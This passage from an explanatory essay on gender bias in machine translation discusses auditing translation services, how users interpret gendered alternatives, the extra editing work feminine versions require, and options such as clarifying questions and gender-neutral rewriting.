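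Auditors who write their own test sentences don't need users' texts, so their work raises no privacy concern. To measure how often alternatives appear for the texts people really enter, they would need the company's records. The company could let them work with those records on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for sensitive systems and note that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under comparable conditions.

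Marking one translation "default" might lead users to think it is the recommended one, which would defeat the purpose of showing two equal versions. Companies could avoid this by disclosing the default only through the API or on a separate page for researchers. They might also fear bad publicity, since a company that reported defaults that were 80% masculine could look worse than a competitor that reported nothing. A common reporting format for all the services would reduce that disadvantage.

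Even with disclosure, auditors would still need to run independent tests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company can defeat a comparison of two sources if the auditor relies on the company's own estimate of how often the sources should disagree. For example, if Google told auditors to expect mismatches in 20% of sentences, a real difference of that size would look normal. Auditors would have to measure the normal rate themselves and keep some test sentences secret so that a company couldn't prepare for them.

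## Whether readers can use the alternatives, and what could replace them

An audit can measure how often a service shows two versions, but not whether users can choose between them, which depends on what they know. Someone writing to a Spanish landlord about a lawyer knows the lawyer's gender but may not read Spanish, so they need the gender labels to choose. Someone reading a Turkish letter in English translation can tell "he" from "she" without labels, but if they don't know which is correct, the two versions show them only that the Turkish doesn't specify gender.

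Google's message "Gender-specific translations are limited" helps the letter writer least, because someone who reads no Spanish can't supply the missing version.

### Whom the labels describe

Fairslator's author argues that Google's labels are a poor guide for people who can't read the target language. "Feminine" and "masculine" are terms from linguistics, and they don't indicate whom they describe. The author's example is "How do you like your new doctor?", which in Spanish could be:

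- Masculine: *¿Qué te parece tu nuevo médico?*
- Feminine: *¿Qué te parece tu nueva médica?*

Only the words for the doctor differ, but the English sentence also involves a speaker and the person addressed, so a user who reads no Spanish could attach the label to any of the three. A woman who takes "feminine" to mean that a woman is speaking will choose that translation, which is right only if the doctor is a woman. If half of all doctors are men, she will be wrong half the time, no better than if she had chosen at random.

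For some sentences, even a user who understands the labels may not find a correct translation among the alternatives. In "I'm tired of my new doctor", Spanish marks the gender of both the speaker and the doctor. A woman with a male doctor needs *Estoy cansada de mi nuevo médico*, so neither an all-masculine nor an all-feminine version is right for her.

Fairslator instead shows users a question that reuses words from the source, such as "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?" Its author suspects that Google can't do this because its software detects only that a sentence contains something feminine or masculine, not which person that applies to. But Microsoft's 2023 system identifies the person whose gender is ambiguous before it builds an alternative, and Apple's model links each pair of gendered forms to a person, so either company could label a version "the doctor is a woman".

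The author is promoting a rival tool and jokes about it: "surprise surprise, Fairslator comes out as the winner". He calls his judgment of the two interfaces subjective and reports no user tests. The doctor example doesn't need one, because it rests on the wording of the labels, but it doesn't show how often real users misread them.

No published study seems to have tested whether people notice labeled alternatives, choose the right one, or trust a translation more when they see two. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation from before May 2024. Only 24 involved people in assessing bias. Of those, 18 had people judge a model's output, five were surveys, and one was a project that brought in the affected community. The review mentions no experiment in which people chose between labeled translations. However, it covered only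 one archive of language technology research, and the companies may have run unpublished tests.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people who read no Spanish a set of English sentences, tell them who each person is, and count how often they choose the matching translation. Half the participants would see the labels "feminine" and "masculine", and the other half would see "the doctor is a woman" and "the doctor is a man".

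### The work of correcting a masculine default

Savoldi and colleagues studied what people have to do when they get only one version. They asked 88 people (74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students) to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one person made the translation feminine and another made it masculine. Both started from the same output, so a consistent difference in effort had to come from gender. None of the participants knew the study's purpose beforehand.

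The table gives the total time for each batch of 250 sentences and the number of edits per 100 words.

| Sentences | Into | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits, feminine | Edits, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender stated | Italian | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| First-person sentences from talks, gender open | Italian | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
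| Biographies, gender open | Italian | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Biographies, gender open | Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Biographies, gender open | German | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Biographies, gender open (students) | Italian | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about 3.2 times as many edits (the paper's introduction gives four times). People changed 221 of every 250 sentences to make them feminine but 64 to make them masculine, because most of Google's translations were already masculine.

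The reported difference in time is probably too large. The researchers didn't count the time spent reading sentences that needed no correction, and far more of the masculine sentences needed none. If reading a sentence that needed no correction took ten seconds (an invented figure), the feminine sentences would take about 1.5 times as long as the masculine ones, instead of 2.2 times.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated prices for the professionals' Italian work. Under one common scheme, the customer pays 35% of the normal rate per word when there are fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% when there are 10 to 20. For a batch of 5,629 words, the masculine version would cost €177.30 and the feminine €202.63, or 14% more. The feminine version averaged 10.92 edits per 100 words, just above the threshold, so a slightly better translation would have removed the price difference. If the customer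 pays a fixed rate per word, both versions cost the same and the translator isn't paid for the extra work.

These figures measure the gap in quality of service between women and men. They also give a rough estimate of how much work a second version could save, since the masculine columns show how much remains when the gender is mostly right from the start. For the Italian biographies that leave the gender open, professionals could save up to 1 hour 41 minutes per batch, or about 24 seconds a sentence. At 40% coverage, the saving would fall to about 40 minutes. Where the service offers no alternative, as with uploaded documents, whoever needs the feminine is left with all the extra work.

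Even when the biographies stated the gender, feminine versions took 47 minutes longer, probably because Google sometimes ignored words like "she". Offering a second version is not the right fix for that.

All the participants could read the translations. A woman who translates her biography into a language she can't read wouldn't notice the masculine forms, so she would spend no extra time correcting them and would send the biography out with them in place.

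An automatic score would have predicted little of this. The gap between feminine and masculine BLEU scores, the type of measure Apple's researchers used, correlated only weakly with the gap in edits (−0.19, where −1 would be a perfect match). That figure compares single sentences, so averages over a whole test set may be more reliable.

### Asking the user

Some designers think a service should ask the user which gender is meant instead of showing a pair of translations. A text about ten people whose gender is unspecified has 1,024 possible versions, but the service would need to ask at most ten questions. The user can also answer in the source language, without reading the translation.

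DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* uses the word "lawyer" to explain its Clarify feature. German has separate words for a male and a female lawyer, as well as gender-neutral terms, and Clarify helps the user choose among them. Google's pairs don't include a gender-neutral option, which matters to users who don't know the person's gender or don't want to state it.

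Answering questions takes time and attention. In DeepL's account of the project, product designer Freddie Sukprasong says one of the main challenges is the risk of overwhelming users, since Clarify asks about much more than gender. The team groups related questions so that users don't have to answer the same one repeatedly. Early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce their questions, and the released version takes about two.

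The engineer Simon Lenz describes feeling "confident that there are no ambiguities because I can see the questions". That confidence may be misplaced, because if Clarify misses an ambiguity, it shows no question and the user sees the same screen as for an unambiguous text. In its account, DeepL reports that customers feel more confident but gives no figure for how often Clarify misses an ambiguity.

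Asking the user which gender is meant also works only if the user knows. Someone writing about a lawyer usually knows the lawyer's gender, but someone reading a translated news article usually doesn't, so their choice would be a guess, like the model's.

Fairslator and DeepL can both do this without changing the translation model. Fairslator treats the model as a black box and rewrites its output with hand-written grammar rules, so it can work with Google Translate or DeepL. DeepL runs its questions separately from the translation, and a user who ignores them is left with whatever gender the model produced.

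In Google's newest feature, the user asks the questions. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, announced two buttons that accompany the alternative phrasings in the Translate app. "Understand" summarizes how the alternatives differ, and "ask" lets the user ask follow-up questions, such as how people express something in a particular country. The announcement doesn't mention gender. Even if "ask" handles questions about gender well, the user must first suspect that there is something to ask, and someone who reads no Spanish can't tell that from *el abogado*.

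### Neutral wording in English

A gender-neutral translation requires no action from the user. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues tested one way of producing it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), using GATE X-E, Microsoft's set of sentences translated from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2022, only the English translation and instructed it to replace gendered pronouns with singular "they" and change nothing else. With five examples in the prompt, 96.8% to 98.9% of the rewritten sentences were correct, depending on the source language, compared with 94.4% to 96.2% for an older rule-based program.

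The neutral version also makes the gendered ones easier to produce. It settles which "her" or "his" is meant, because each neutral form has only one use:

| Use | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| I called … | her | him | them |
| … book | her | his | their |
| The book is … | hers | his | theirs |

If the neutral version of "The teacher compared my poem with one of his" ends in "theirs", the feminine version must end in "hers". A short program can therefore look up the right form without a language model to rank the candidates. In every language, at least 98.4% of the masculine and feminine versions this method produced were correct.

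The results cover only the 2,654 of the set's 5,828 sentences (46%) in which pronouns alone show gender. Nearly all the others contain a gendered noun such as "sister", and even GPT-4 had trouble with those sentences in the researchers' later tests.

Readers may take "they" as a plural. The rewriting also happens after translation, so the translation model still writes "he". Retraining can change the model's output. *Translate With Care* describes training a model to write "one", but the resulting English was stiffer.

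### Neutral wording in German, Italian and Spanish

Languages that mark gender on nouns and adjectives have no equivalent of a simple switch to "they". Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, used sentences from the European Parliament for which professional translators had written neutral versions. One of them begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law":

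| Language | Usual masculine form | Neutral version | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *i pensionati* | *le persone pensionate* | pensioned people |
| German | *die Rentner* | *die Menschen in Rente* | people in retirement |
| Spanish | *los pensionistas* | *hay pensionistas que …* | there are pensioners who … |

The Italian and German versions are longer but keep the meaning. The Spanish version is a weaker claim, because some pensioners can favor a law that most pensioners oppose.

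There is also no standard gender-neutral version of a sentence for a program to look up. When three translators per language made the same 200 sentences gender-neutral, they used identical wording for only 9% to 15% of them.

The researchers then tested five open language models released in 2024 on translation from English into these three languages and Greek. Each model had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The labels were mostly right, but the models often labeled a sentence neutral and then gave it a gendered translation. Detailed guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with the larger models.

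The researchers also traced which parts of the prompt influenced the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B. The label "neutral" had about the same influence on gendered translations as on neutral ones. In that model at least, recognizing an ambiguous sentence and translating it without specifying gender are separate abilities, so a service that becomes good at detecting ambiguity won't automatically become good at neutral translation. Newer models may do considerably better. But guidelines in a prompt affect only the request that contains them, not the model's default behavior.

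### People who use neither "he" nor "she"

Neutral wording can also serve people whom neither gendered version fits. Some use singular "they", and others use newer pronouns, called neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ey". In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled these pronouns. The services have changed their models since, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

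Only half the English-to-Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The services often copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged. When they translated these pronouns, they produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. "Olivia found eir ring" became German *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a type of ring.

The clearest failure was in translation from Danish into English. Danish has a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, and English has a ready equivalent in singular "they", but the services never used "they" and wrote "he" about 72% of the time. The difficulty of neutral wording in English can't explain that result, which looks like the models' masculine default.

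Lauscher and colleagues also asked people who might be affected how a service should translate their pronouns. Most of the 44 participants in the main survey were in their twenties, and they described their gender in many ways. The most popular answer was to use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity, but there was no consensus, and many preferred translations that avoid gender. The researchers therefore recommended letting users set a preference where possible. A saved setting would take less effort than answering the question for every text, but it would help only with people whose pronouns the user knows.

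### What each option costs

| Option | Effort for the user | Effect on the wording | Coverage | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled pair | one choice | natural | leaves out mixed pairs when there are two people | unchanged if a rewriter supplies the second version |
| Questions | up to one answer per person | natural | English and German in DeepL's case | unchanged |
| Neutral English | none | can sound plural | best where only pronouns show gender | unchanged by rewriting, changed by retraining |
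| Neutral German, Italian or Spanish | none | longer, and can shift the meaning | unreliable in the open models of 2024 | unchanged by a prompt |

The best choice depends mostly on who uses the translation. Asking the user about gender suits writers who know the person they are writing about but can't check the result. Neutral wording is better for automated translation and for readers who can't find out the person's gender, provided the target language allows it without awkward phrasing. A labeled pair is most useful to people who know whom the text is about and can read both versions, but these people are also best able to correct a single translation themselves.

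Asking users questions and rewriting sentences neutrally can mask a skewed default, just as showing a second version can. If a neutral rewriter correctly rewrote 97 of 100 gendered sentences, some of the other three would keep the model's original pronoun, which for most of today's models would usually be "he".
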